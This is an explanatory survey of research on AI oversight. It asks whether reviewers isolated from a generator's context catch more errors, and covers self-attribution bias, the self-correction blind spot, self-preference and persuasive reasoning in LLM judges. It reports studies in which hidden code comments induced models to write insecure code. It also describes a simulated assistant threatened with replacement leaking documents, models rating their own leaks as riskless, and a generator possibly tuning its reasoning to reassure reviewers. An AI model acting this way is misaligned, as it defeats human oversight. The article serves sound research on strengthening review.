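# Information isolation in AI oversight: can a reviewer without the author's context find what same-context reviewers miss?

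## What an isolated reviewer is, and why seeing less could help

In AI oversight, information isolation means withholding from a reviewer some of the information an AI system had while it worked. Language models now write code, reports and analyses faster than people can read them, and the results need checking before anyone relies on them. Often the model that produced the work also checks it in the same conversation, where it has the request, the constraints and the reasons for every choice. An isolated reviewer gets little beyond the finished work, which could be an advantage as well as a handicap.

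The *generator* is the system that produced the work, and the *artifact* is the work itself (a file of code, a document, an answer). The *production context* is everything the generator had available while making the artifact: instructions, conversation, its own reasoning, drafts, and the output of tools it ran. A *reviewer* is any person or model that judges the artifact. A model does *same-context review* when it judges the artifact with the production context still in its input. An *isolated reviewer* is a reviewer deliberately denied some or all of that context. The easiest way to get one is to open a *fresh session*, a new run of a model with no memory of the session that made the artifact.

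For an experiment on fresh-session review in *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted errors in AI-written files, including a calculator of Korean business days. Python numbers the days of the week from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, so the function's weekend test, `weekday() >= 6`, catches only Sunday. The test should be `>= 5`. As written, the function counts every Saturday as a business day, so a payment due "in ten business days" falls due too early.

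A reviewer who reads only the code will probably flag this, and in Song's file the flag is right. If the client had said earlier in the conversation that Saturdays are working days at his firm, the same code would be correct, and flagging it would be a mistake that a reviewer with the conversation would not make. If the conversation instead contained only the generator's own note that the condition "covers the weekend", a reviewer who read the note might accept it and miss the bug. A comment in the code stating the client's rule would let both reviewers judge the condition correctly.

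### What to withhold

"Isolation" covers several different deprivations, and they do different things.

- The conversation and the generator's reasoning. Without them the reviewer has no assurance about the weekend to lean on, and no way to learn of the Saturday rule either.
- The authorship. A reviewer can judge code without knowing whether a stranger, a senior engineer or the reviewing model itself wrote it. This costs little, since the author's name says almost nothing about whether Saturday counts.
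- Earlier verdicts. A second reviewer who knows that the first one passed the function is no longer giving a separate opinion.
- The task instructions. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, calls this "information restriction" and treats it as a separate matter from removing the conversation. A reviewer without the instructions can judge only whether the code is sound in itself. A flawless function that counts calendar days would pass, though the client had asked for business days.
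- The artifact itself, or part of it. The reviewer then works out the answer again and compares the two afterwards, which is *re-derivation*.

Working systems mix these. *OpenSkill* (2026), a system in which AI agents build their own skills, has a verifier that runs in a fresh session and sees the output files but not the creator's conversation, reasoning or code. It recomputes the expected values from the inputs and the task rules, or takes them from reference material that the system looked up separately. It keeps its own test script and list of failures from round to round, so it is isolated from the creator but not from its own past judgments. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, lets its verifiers read the claim under review but gives them their own instructions and computational tools, so they can reach the result by another route or test it on special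 cases.

The mixing makes comparisons hard to interpret. One of Song's reviewers works in the original session with the full history, and a second also sees its own first review. A third gets the original request and the artifact in a new session, and a fourth gets only the artifact. The fourth therefore lacks three things the first has: the conversation, the request, and any sign that the model wrote the artifact. If the fourth does better, we can't tell from that comparison which removal caused the improvement.

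### Independence of context, model and organisation

Withholding information from a reviewer creates one kind of independence, which Song expresses by contrasting two probabilities. A context-independent reviewer produces findings according to P(findings | artifact), while a same-context reviewer produces them according to P(findings | artifact, G), where G is the transcript of the generating session. Both reviewers can be the same model. *Model independence* means that the reviewer is a different model, ideally from a different developer. Song notes that a different developer does not guarantee different training data or different mistakes, and models do share many of their errors.

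*Organisational independence*, the oldest of the three, means that the reviewer's pay, appointment and continued work do not depend on the party under review. Builders of spacecraft and weapons have long used it under the name independent verification and validation (IV&V). NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* gives the standard division into technical, managerial and financial independence. Managerial independence concerns who chooses what to examine, and financial independence concerns who controls the budget. Technical independence is the closest to context independence. According to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a 1993 report on the Space Shuttle's software, the checking team must form its own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers, because this "fresh viewpoint" catches subtle errors that ordinary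 testing misses. The team should also have its own tools, or run extra tests on any it shares, in case a common tool masks an error.

However, the same chapter calls for reviewers who know the system or can learn it fast, and it says the greatest value of the work comes from the exchange between reviewers and developers. It also reports two observations from the US Air Force: the mere presence of a capable outside team gave developers a reason to do better work, but the further the team was removed from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could use them.

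A reviewer can easily have one of the three kinds of independence without the others. A fresh session of the generator's own model has only context independence. A rival developer's model that reads the complete transcript has only model independence. An outside auditor whose contract the audited company cannot cancel may have organisational independence and still accept the company's account of events without checking it.

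### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a file contains five real errors, the Saturday bug among them. A reviewer reports four problems, of which two are real, again including the Saturday bug. *Recall* is the share of real errors found, here 2/5 or 40%. *Precision* is the share of reported errors that are real, 2/4 or 50%. The other two reports are *false alarms*. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

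```
F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40) ≈ 0.44
```

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything. If five lines of a hundred-line file each contain one error, a reviewer who flags every line has perfect recall, 5% precision and an F1 below 0.1.

If the client says that Saturdays are working days, the file has four real errors instead of five, the reviewer has found one of them, and three of the four reports are false alarms. Recall, precision and F1 all drop to 25%, though neither the code nor the review has changed. Any such score depends on an answer key, which in turn depends on facts that may exist only in the production context.

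Some experiments have reviewers give a rating instead of a list of problems. The usual measure for these is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a reviewer rates a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. For example, suppose a reviewer rates three correct functions 9, 7 and 4 out of ten, and two faulty ones 6 and 2. There are six ways to pair a correct function with a faulty one. The reviewer rates the correct function higher in every pair except the one with ratings of 4 and 6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

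Recall can change while AUROC stays the same, which helps show whether a reviewer has become more lenient or worse at telling good work from bad. If the reviewer rejects anything rated below 7, it rejects both faulty functions and one correct one. If it then adds a point to every rating, the faulty function rated 6 rises to 7 and passes. Recall halves, but AUROC stays at 0.83. Shared context could cause either problem. A stricter pass mark would correct the leniency but wouldn't make the reviewer better at telling good work from bad.

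### Good's theorem

Anyone who argues for isolation has to answer the British statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian decision-maker. Such a decision-maker assigns probabilities to the possibilities, revises them by conditional probability as evidence comes in, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies forerunners of Good's result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and L. J. Savage's work on decision theory.

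The business-day function will do to explain it. A reviewer who has read only the code thinks it 80% likely that the condition is a bug. Flagging a real bug is worth 10 to her, flagging correct code costs 5, and silence is worth 0. Flagging now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. Suppose that she can first read the conversation at no cost, and that it will reveal the client's rule for certain. Then she flags in the 80% of cases where the bug is real, keeps quiet in the rest, and expects 8. If the conversation turns out to be about something else, she flags anyway and still expects 7. She can't expect less than 7, because flagging regardless of what she reads is always open to her. In general, for actions A and possible observations E:

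```
Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)  ≥  maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)
```

On the left, the decision-maker picks the best action after each observation, and on the right, she commits to a single action beforehand. The left side is strictly greater unless the same action is best whatever she observes. Good extended this to evidence a person already holds by treating a look at one's own records as another free observation. So it seems that a reviewer who can easily open the transcript should read it.

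The proof is valid, so seeing less can help only if one of its assumptions fails. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, point out that information is "free" only if getting it takes no money or time and forgoes no other opportunities, and that looking must not change the facts that determine whether an action succeeds. Real reviewers also fall short of what the theorem requires of a decision-maker. According to Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, she must be certain that she will choose the option she considers best, keep her preferences fixed, and update by conditional probability.

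Seeing less could help, first, because reviewers weigh evidence badly. Savage's version of the argument, which Wheeler quotes, depends on a person being "free to ignore the observation". But a language model computes its answer from everything in its input, and nothing guarantees that a misleading line gets a weight of zero. Suppose the reviewer who was 80% sure of the bug reads the generator's remark that the condition covers the weekend. The remark is worthless as evidence, since the generator would have written it whether or not the bug was there. If it still lowers her confidence to 30%, flagging now looks worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so she keeps quiet and gives up an option worth 7 for one worth 0. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos for a list of such failures, which includes taking a signal at face value, forgetfulness and wishful thinking. Song suspects that something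 similar happens in language models, where the first output acts as an anchor and the model ends up rationalising it in the same session.

A reviewer's attention is also limited. Song puts a typical production session at 50,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or piece of a word) and a fresh review at about 5,000. The paper cites earlier work in which models neglected the middle of long inputs and did worse as inputs grew. This is a real departure from Good's assumptions, but it supports isolation only weakly. Good explicitly set aside the cost of using evidence, and the natural remedy for an overlong transcript is a shorter one. For example, a reviewer could easily read two lines that include the client's rule on Saturdays.

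A more serious problem is that the party under review often supplies the evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that the record of an agent's run may leave out the final state of the files or systems it worked on, so a verifier relying on the record can judge only what the agent wrote down. Unlike an ideal Bayesian, a reviewer who takes the record at face value won't allow for how it was selected. The artifact is also a selection. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer who has passing tests and a compact list of changed lines but may never have seen the riskiest decisions. Direct inspection helps in both cases. Running the business-day function on a Saturday shows what it does, whatever anyone wrote about it, though it can't show what the client wanted.

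The system under review may also react to what the reviewer knows. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players earn 2 each as long as neither knows which of two states the world is in. If the second player learns the state, and the first knows that she has, the first player switches moves and the second earns at most 1.5, so she would have done better to refuse the information. Similarly, if training rewards a generator for passing review, its written reasoning might drift towards whatever reassures the reviewers who read it.

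The last departure is that Good's theorem is about one person's own decision, while organisations often combine several people's verdicts. Suppose three reviewers each miss the Saturday bug 40% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of cases. If the second and third see the first verdict and go along with it, all three miss it in 40% of cases. Each may be acting sensibly, since a colleague's verdict is evidence, but the second and third reviews then catch nothing the first missed. Song mentions a pilot of his own, not peer reviewed, in which a chain of AI reviewers could see the conclusions of earlier stages and only confirmed them.

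Isolation might therefore help, but this is unproven. It helps if the context misleads a given reviewer more than it informs them, which has to be measured. A middle course is *staged disclosure*, in which the reviewer records a judgment on the artifact alone, then sees the conversation. The generator's account can't influence that first judgment, and the reviewer can still use the client's remark about Saturdays to dismiss a false alarm.

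### Writing for a reader who was not there

Isolation could also help even if it doesn't make reviewers better at finding problems. An author who knows that the reviewer will see only the artifact has to explain the work in the artifact itself, where later readers will find the explanation too.

Software engineers already work this way to some extent. Google's *How to write code review comments* advises that when a reviewer asks what a piece of code means, the developer should usually make the code clearer, or occasionally add a comment to it. An explanation left only in the review tool doesn't help people who read the code later. The guide makes an exception for reviewers new to the area, who may need an explanation of something its normal readers would already know.

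Auditing has a rule based on the same idea. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires working papers from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement can understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. If someone finds a gap after the file has closed, an oral explanation alone isn't enough to fill it. The board's proposal drew on what PCAOB background material calls a "reviewability" standard in the rules for US government audits. The unconnected auditor gets plenty of information about how the work was done, all of it in writing. The rule therefore supports documentation, and supports withholding information only as a way to test whether the documentation is good enough.

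An AI generator must be given the incentive, for example by an instruction to write for a reader who hasn't seen the conversation, or by training in which isolated reviewers grade its work. Even then, a comment is only the generator's claim. If the code includes the comment "client counts Saturdays as working days" but the client never said this, the isolated reviewer will pass the bug, and only someone with access to the conversation can catch it.

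## How models judge work they take to be their own

The easiest way to have a model check its work is to ask in the same conversation. For example, a user might ask a model to rate a patch (a set of code changes) it has just written. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models often rate their work more favourably this way than when the identical work appears in a new conversation. Only the work's place in the model's input changes, so neither quality nor style can explain the gap.

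A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's, where the assistant is the model itself. The experiments compare three formats:

- Same turn: the model writes the patch and its rating in one response.
- Previous turn: the patch sits in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- New context: the patch arrives in a user's message at the start of a fresh session, together with the issue it is supposed to fix.

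The new-context reviewer still gets the task description. If it is harsher, that isn't because it doesn't know what the code was for.

Khullar and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (they count ten but name eleven), including Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. For code correctness, they used SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works, and picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve. For code security, they hid fake maintainer comments in the source files with instructions to do something unsafe, such as write a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed those instructions. The computer-use tasks included phishing emails, malware pop-ups and an office simulation in which an assistant threatened with replacement can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

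When GPT-5 rated the correctness of its own code patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same turn. This means it ranked a broken patch above a working one about 1% of the time in a new context and 11% in the same turn. The AUROC fell because self-attribution raised the ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones, so a stricter pass mark wouldn't fix the review.

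In one of the security settings, self-attribution made a reviewer five times more likely to approve a patch that had followed a hidden instruction. That could be a rise from 2% to 10% or a much more serious one from 15% to 75%. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

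### What sets the bias off

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a patch usually had little effect on how risky the model rated the patch. They kept insecure patches in the new-context format and changed only the statement of authorship. The prompt attributed the patch to the model itself or to another model, or didn't mention an author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Putting the patch in the assistant's own turn lowered the perceived risk much more. A developer who deletes "you wrote this" from the prompt but still asks in the same conversation therefore removes very little of the bias.

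Labels do have some effect, though. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated sets of story ingredients that the models had picked from a common pool. The same set scored about 0.43 points higher on a scale of 1 to 7 when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed the set to "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, regardless of who had actually made the selection. The two findings are closer than they look, since 0.43 points is about 7% of that scale's range and half a point is 5% of a ten-point range. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label added only 0.2 points out of 10 to the overall score and slightly lowered the feasibility score. Both tasks are matters of taste,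 and it remains open whether a label would change a judgment about code that either passes or fails its tests.

Actual authorship matters much more. Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and one another's patches, both in a new context and in the self-attributed format. The inflation was concentrated where the same model wrote and reviewed the patch. Other models' patches gained less, so the self-attributed format doesn't simply make any patch look better. Khullar and colleagues infer that the models recognise their own answers, but the researchers don't know how. The bias doesn't require the generator's private reasoning, because it also appeared after the experimenters removed that reasoning from the conversation.

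This makes the bias easy to overlook. Developers usually test a reviewer on a fixed collection of good and bad examples, because they already know the right answers. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC was 0.99 even in the self-attributed formats. A developer who relied on that test would expect nearly perfect review and set the pass mark accordingly, then get something closer to 0.9 once the model was grading its own fresh output. (This particular comparison changes the reviewer along with the authorship, so the tests across many pairs of models are better evidence.)

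The pattern has exceptions. In the fixed computer-use scenarios, the reviewing models showed a noticeable bias even though none of them had generated the actions. Seven of ten models judged fixed essays more harshly when the essays were presented as their own. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was harsher by 2.4 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.7.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. They tested this on only one model and one task, so reasoning may still help elsewhere. The experiments are also short and simple compared with a coding agent's session, which can run to hundreds of steps, with the early ones compressed into a summary. The results don't show whether the bias grows or fades over such a session.

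### The self-correction blind spot

Khullar and colleagues asked models for a rating, whereas *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measures whether a model corrects an error without being asked to check. In the "internal" condition, Tsui writes a wrong statement into the model's own turn, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and lets the model continue. In the "external" condition, he puts the same question and wrong statement in the user's message. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own turn, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

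The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui computes the *self-correction blind spot* from the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right answer:

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy, error in model's own turn)
               / (accuracy, error in user's message)
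```

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recovered from 65.2% of the errors in the school problems when they came from the user, but from only 1.9% when they were in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without a reasoning mode (they don't work through a problem at length before answering) was 64.5%. The closed models had smaller but still large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Even on the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of those in its own turn.

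Appending the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. This is strong evidence that the models can correct these errors but don't start doing so unprompted. However, every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the figure doesn't measure how often the same prompt might lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

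Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows anyone changing course. In five ordinary collections of training conversations, the median example contained no words that typically introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from the first of these two reduced its blind spot by 76%. On the school problems, part of the reduction came from a fall in its accuracy with user errors, from 65.2% to 55.6%, but its accuracy with errors in its own turn also rose, from 1.9% to 36.3%. Reasoning models, whose training contains many such corrections, had a small or negative blind spot.

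Tsui also recorded the internal activations of two small models (the numbers a model computes as it reads) at the end of the error in both conditions and took the average difference. When he subtracted this difference from Llama's activations as it processed an error in its own turn, its accuracy on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect, so the position of the error does cause some of the failure. "Wait" barely moves the activations in this direction, so it must work some other way. The experiment can't separate the effect of whose turn the error is in from the effect of continuing a turn rather than starting a new one, so Tsui makes no claim about authorship itself.

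A difference in task may explain why Tsui finds a large effect with errors the model never made, while Khullar and colleagues find that the bias is often weak on work the model didn't write. A request for a rating already prompts the model to check the work, much as "Wait" does, so the failure to start checking would disappear and only the leniency towards its own work would remain. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it would also explain why reasoning models do well on Tsui's benchmark while extra reasoning didn't reliably help Claude Sonnet 4 judge its own code.

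Planted errors may also overstate how much a change of position helps. When Tsui took real errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Because he had selected errors the models had already missed, a second look in any position might have produced a few of those catches. The models may be unable to recognise the other 90% or so in any position.

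### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, explain the effect by the way errors spread while a model writes. At each step the model has an internal state, which depends on the state before it. A matrix called the Jacobian describes how much a small disturbance in one state changes the next. Multiplying these matrices over T steps gives an operator F, and its spectral radius ρ (the size of its largest eigenvalue) determines whether a disturbance dies out or persists when F is applied again and again. The theory has two main claims:

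```
the blind spot occurs                  if and only if   ρ ≥ 1
a word like "Wait" starts correction   if and only if   κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)
```

Here κ is the relative size of the push that the word gives to the internal state.

Only Petrova and Vejsiu have tested their theory, using four text models and several image and video generators. They estimate a ρ of 1.31 and a blind spot of 64.2% for Llama-3-8B, and a ρ of 0.74 and a blind spot of 7.4% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The two text models with ρ below 1 are also the two trained to reason, so these results can't distinguish their theory from Tsui's training-data explanation.

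The second claim fails in the cases it is supposed to explain. Once ρ reaches 1, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the formula is uninformative there, and say that training must first lower ρ. But "Wait" works without training on ordinary models, to which they assign a ρ above 1. Their check of "Wait" assumes a ρ of 0.95, but their first claim implies that there is no blind spot at that value.

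A more basic problem is that the theory doesn't explain the difference Tsui measured. The proof treats an external error as fixed text and an internal error as a disturbance that grows during generation. In Tsui's benchmark, the error is fixed text in both conditions, because he wrote it into the model's turn himself. His training-data explanation is less ambitious but has experimental support, since changing the data changed the blind spot.

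### Self-preference

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers when it chooses between texts or scores several of them. A model could show self-preference even when nothing indicates who wrote each text, perhaps because its own phrasing is the most familiar to it. In that case a new context wouldn't help, because the phrasing is part of the artifact.

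It's not clear how much of this is bias, because a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference as the gap between the score a judge gives its own answer and a separate "gold" judgment of the same answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) instead uses tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more on these tasks, and much of that preference was correct. Judges still sometimes picked their own wrong answers, particularly on problems they were bad at solving.

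A judge that can't solve a problem may also guess when it grades the answers, and it will sometimes pick its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On 58 questions that Llama-3.3-70B had got wrong in a general knowledge test, it favoured its own answer over the better one with an average probability of 65.4%. When other models' wrong answers replaced its own, the figure was about 42%, so only the remaining 23 points count as self-preference. GPT-4, judging news summaries, favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones.

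Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some of the remainder is real, notably in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and in larger models generally. Most of the models tested are now old, and for tasks without a checkable answer, other language models judged which text was better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Under the stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found that the benefit was inconsistent and that some Qwen models became more biased.

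Results from the newer models in the story experiment are consistent with this. When selections were unlabelled, seven of the ten models gave their own higher average scores than other models' selections. Chae and colleagues then controlled for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections (at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores). The advantage fell to 0.003 points out of 7. With those two judges included it was 0.18, although a further analysis that let the effect vary between judges found no significant effect. This is good evidence against a general preference for one's own choices. It can't rule out a preference for one's own prose, because the judges saw only lists of ready-made sentences that none of them had written.

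Most of the measured self-preference seems to reflect output quality or guesswork, but a smaller bias remains in some models. The natural remedy for this remaining bias is to use a different model as judge, while self-attribution bias has an easier remedy.

### Moving the work to a new context

A developer can copy the patch out of the assistant's turn and put it in a user's message in a fresh session of the same model. This requires no retraining and removes the cause that Khullar and colleagues identified. On GPT-5's patches, it raised the AUROC from about 0.9 to 0.99. A fresh session takes more computing because it has to process everything again, while a follow-up question can reuse what the model has already computed for the conversation. A developer who keeps the follow-up question to save computing should at least test it on work the same model has just produced, because the problem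 may not show up on a fixed set of examples.

As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues suggest moving both the transcript and the action under review to a new context, so the reviewer doesn't have to know any less. For the business-day function, the reviewer could then read the client's remark about Saturdays and still see the code as someone else's work. But it would also read the generator's defence of the code, which can sway a reviewer even in a new context. Self-attribution bias is therefore a reason to review in a new context, but any case for withholding the transcript needs other evidence.

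## How explanations, labels and earlier verdicts sway a reviewer

Besides the generator's argument for its answer, a transcript may reveal who wrote the work, what an automated tool concluded about it and how earlier reviewers judged it. Any of these can sway even a reviewer that had no part in producing it.

### The generator's reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares how ten models judged the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions collection, getting 116 right and 384 wrong. Each judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure that an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without reasoning first. Qwen3-8B as judge accepted 57.8% of the answers without the reasoning and 88.0% with it, while Claude Sonnet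 4.5 accepted 43.0% without it and 18.8% with it.

The paper defines "overconfidence" as the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, but the published figures add up only as shares of all 500 answers. As published, showing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's overconfidence from 38.2% to 65.8% and lowered Claude's from 22.0% to 5.8%. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, dividing by 0.768 gives the share of wrong answers accepted, which rose from 50% to 86% for Qwen3-8B and fell from 29% to 8% for Claude. The table applies the same correction to answers from two generators. Each cell gives the rate without the reasoning, then with it.

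| Generator | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 26% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 6% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 8% → 22% |

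When Claude saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning, its verdicts were correct more often (84.0% of the time instead of 75.8%), but it also rejected many more right answers. Being stricter raised its accuracy because three quarters of the answers were wrong. If half had been right, the same rates of accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones would have given Claude an accuracy of 81% without the reasoning and 74% with it. Some of its extra doubt is understandable, because the reasoning can show uncertainty that the final answer doesn't. For example, when asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B mentioned both 1957 and 1958 in its reasoning before settling on 1958, which was wrong.

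DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled even the strong judges. GPT-4o and Claude judged about nine in ten answers correctly when they saw only the answers, but little more than half when they also saw the reasoning. With the reasoning, Claude accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so it had become worse at telling them apart, not just more lenient. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it leads to a wrong answer. Whether hiding the reasoning helps therefore depends on the generator as well as the judge, and a developer who tests a judge on one generator's reasoning can't assume that it will be accurate when shown another's.

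Moving the review to a new context may make little difference if the reasoning stays visible. Tu and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B judge its own answers immediately after writing them, and it accepted 61.4%. It accepted 61.7% when a separate prompt included the same answers and reasoning, and 53.7% when the prompt included only the answers. Qwen3-14B behaved similarly, but Qwen3-32B accepted most answers in every condition.

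Judges also respond to how the reasoning reads. The researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, one of them about the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. The same statements had less effect at the end of the reasoning. They have no bearing on whether the answer is right, though a judge might fairly take them as a sign of a confused generator.

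### More lenient, or worse at judging?

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about charts, medical images and other pictures. GPT-5.4 mini supplied 96 wrong and 84 right answers and wrote a plain justification for each. Adding the justification cut the average rejection rate across 14 judges from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right answers.

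To separate leniency from poor judgment, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

```
d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)
c  = ½ · [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]
```

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Like AUROC, d′ measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, while the criterion c measures how demanding the judge is. With the average rates above, adding justifications moves d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and c from −0.46 to −0.84. The justifications therefore made the judges more lenient without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues reached the same result by calculating both measures for each judge and then averaging.

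The length of the added text can't explain this, because filler that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific made the judges slightly stricter on average. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better than plain justifications. But two judges rejected more wrong answers when they saw a justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. Luna also rejected fewer right answers, so the justifications seem to have helped it tell right answers from wrong ones, although it became more lenient on a second set of questions.

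A developer who tracks only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem. In this experiment, average accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. On a set of school mathematics problems in Tu and colleagues' study, the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, because the model then accepted nearly every answer. That included 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

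### Labels and framing in code review

A sentence that contains no argument can have a similar effect. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models to review 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts, and changed only the text around the code. One pair of prompts attributed the code to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. Another pair stressed the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a missed vulnerability. A third included the claim that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

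The stated consequences had the largest effect. Every model found more vulnerabilities after the warning about damage than after the reminder about delays. The difference ranged from 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 36 for Llama 4. Nearly all of the difference came from the reminder, which lowered recall by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt.

The effects of the other cues varied more between models. Claude's recall was 28 points higher when the earlier analysis had supposedly found the code vulnerable than when it had supposedly found it safe, while GPT 5.2's was 9 points lower. The author's seniority changed recall by 13 to 24 points in the five open models and by less than 5 in the three commercial ones. A small overall change can also result from many individual changes that mostly cancel out. Claude changed its verdict on 27 vulnerable functions, 12 in the expected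 direction and 15 in the opposite direction.

Across all 48 combinations of model and cue, recall and false alarms moved together, with each one-point change in recall matched by a change of about 0.99 points in the share of harmless functions flagged. Shahriar and colleagues compare the cues to a volume knob because the cues change how readily a model objects but don't make it better at finding faults. Some individual answers support this. GPT 5.2 missed nine of the vulnerabilities under both the neutral prompt and the junior developer's label. Under the senior engineer's label, it flagged those functions but identified the actual vulnerability in only two.

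However, the models were poor at this task from the start. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so flagging functions at random would give a precision of about 0.5, and the models stayed close to that under every cue. A reviewer that can hardly tell vulnerable code from harmless code has little ability to lose, and anything that makes it flag more will raise recall and false alarms by similar amounts. The results therefore can't show how such cues would affect a competent reviewer. In Tu and colleagues' study, by contrast, the judges were good at assessing DeepSeek's answers until they saw the reasoning, and then became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

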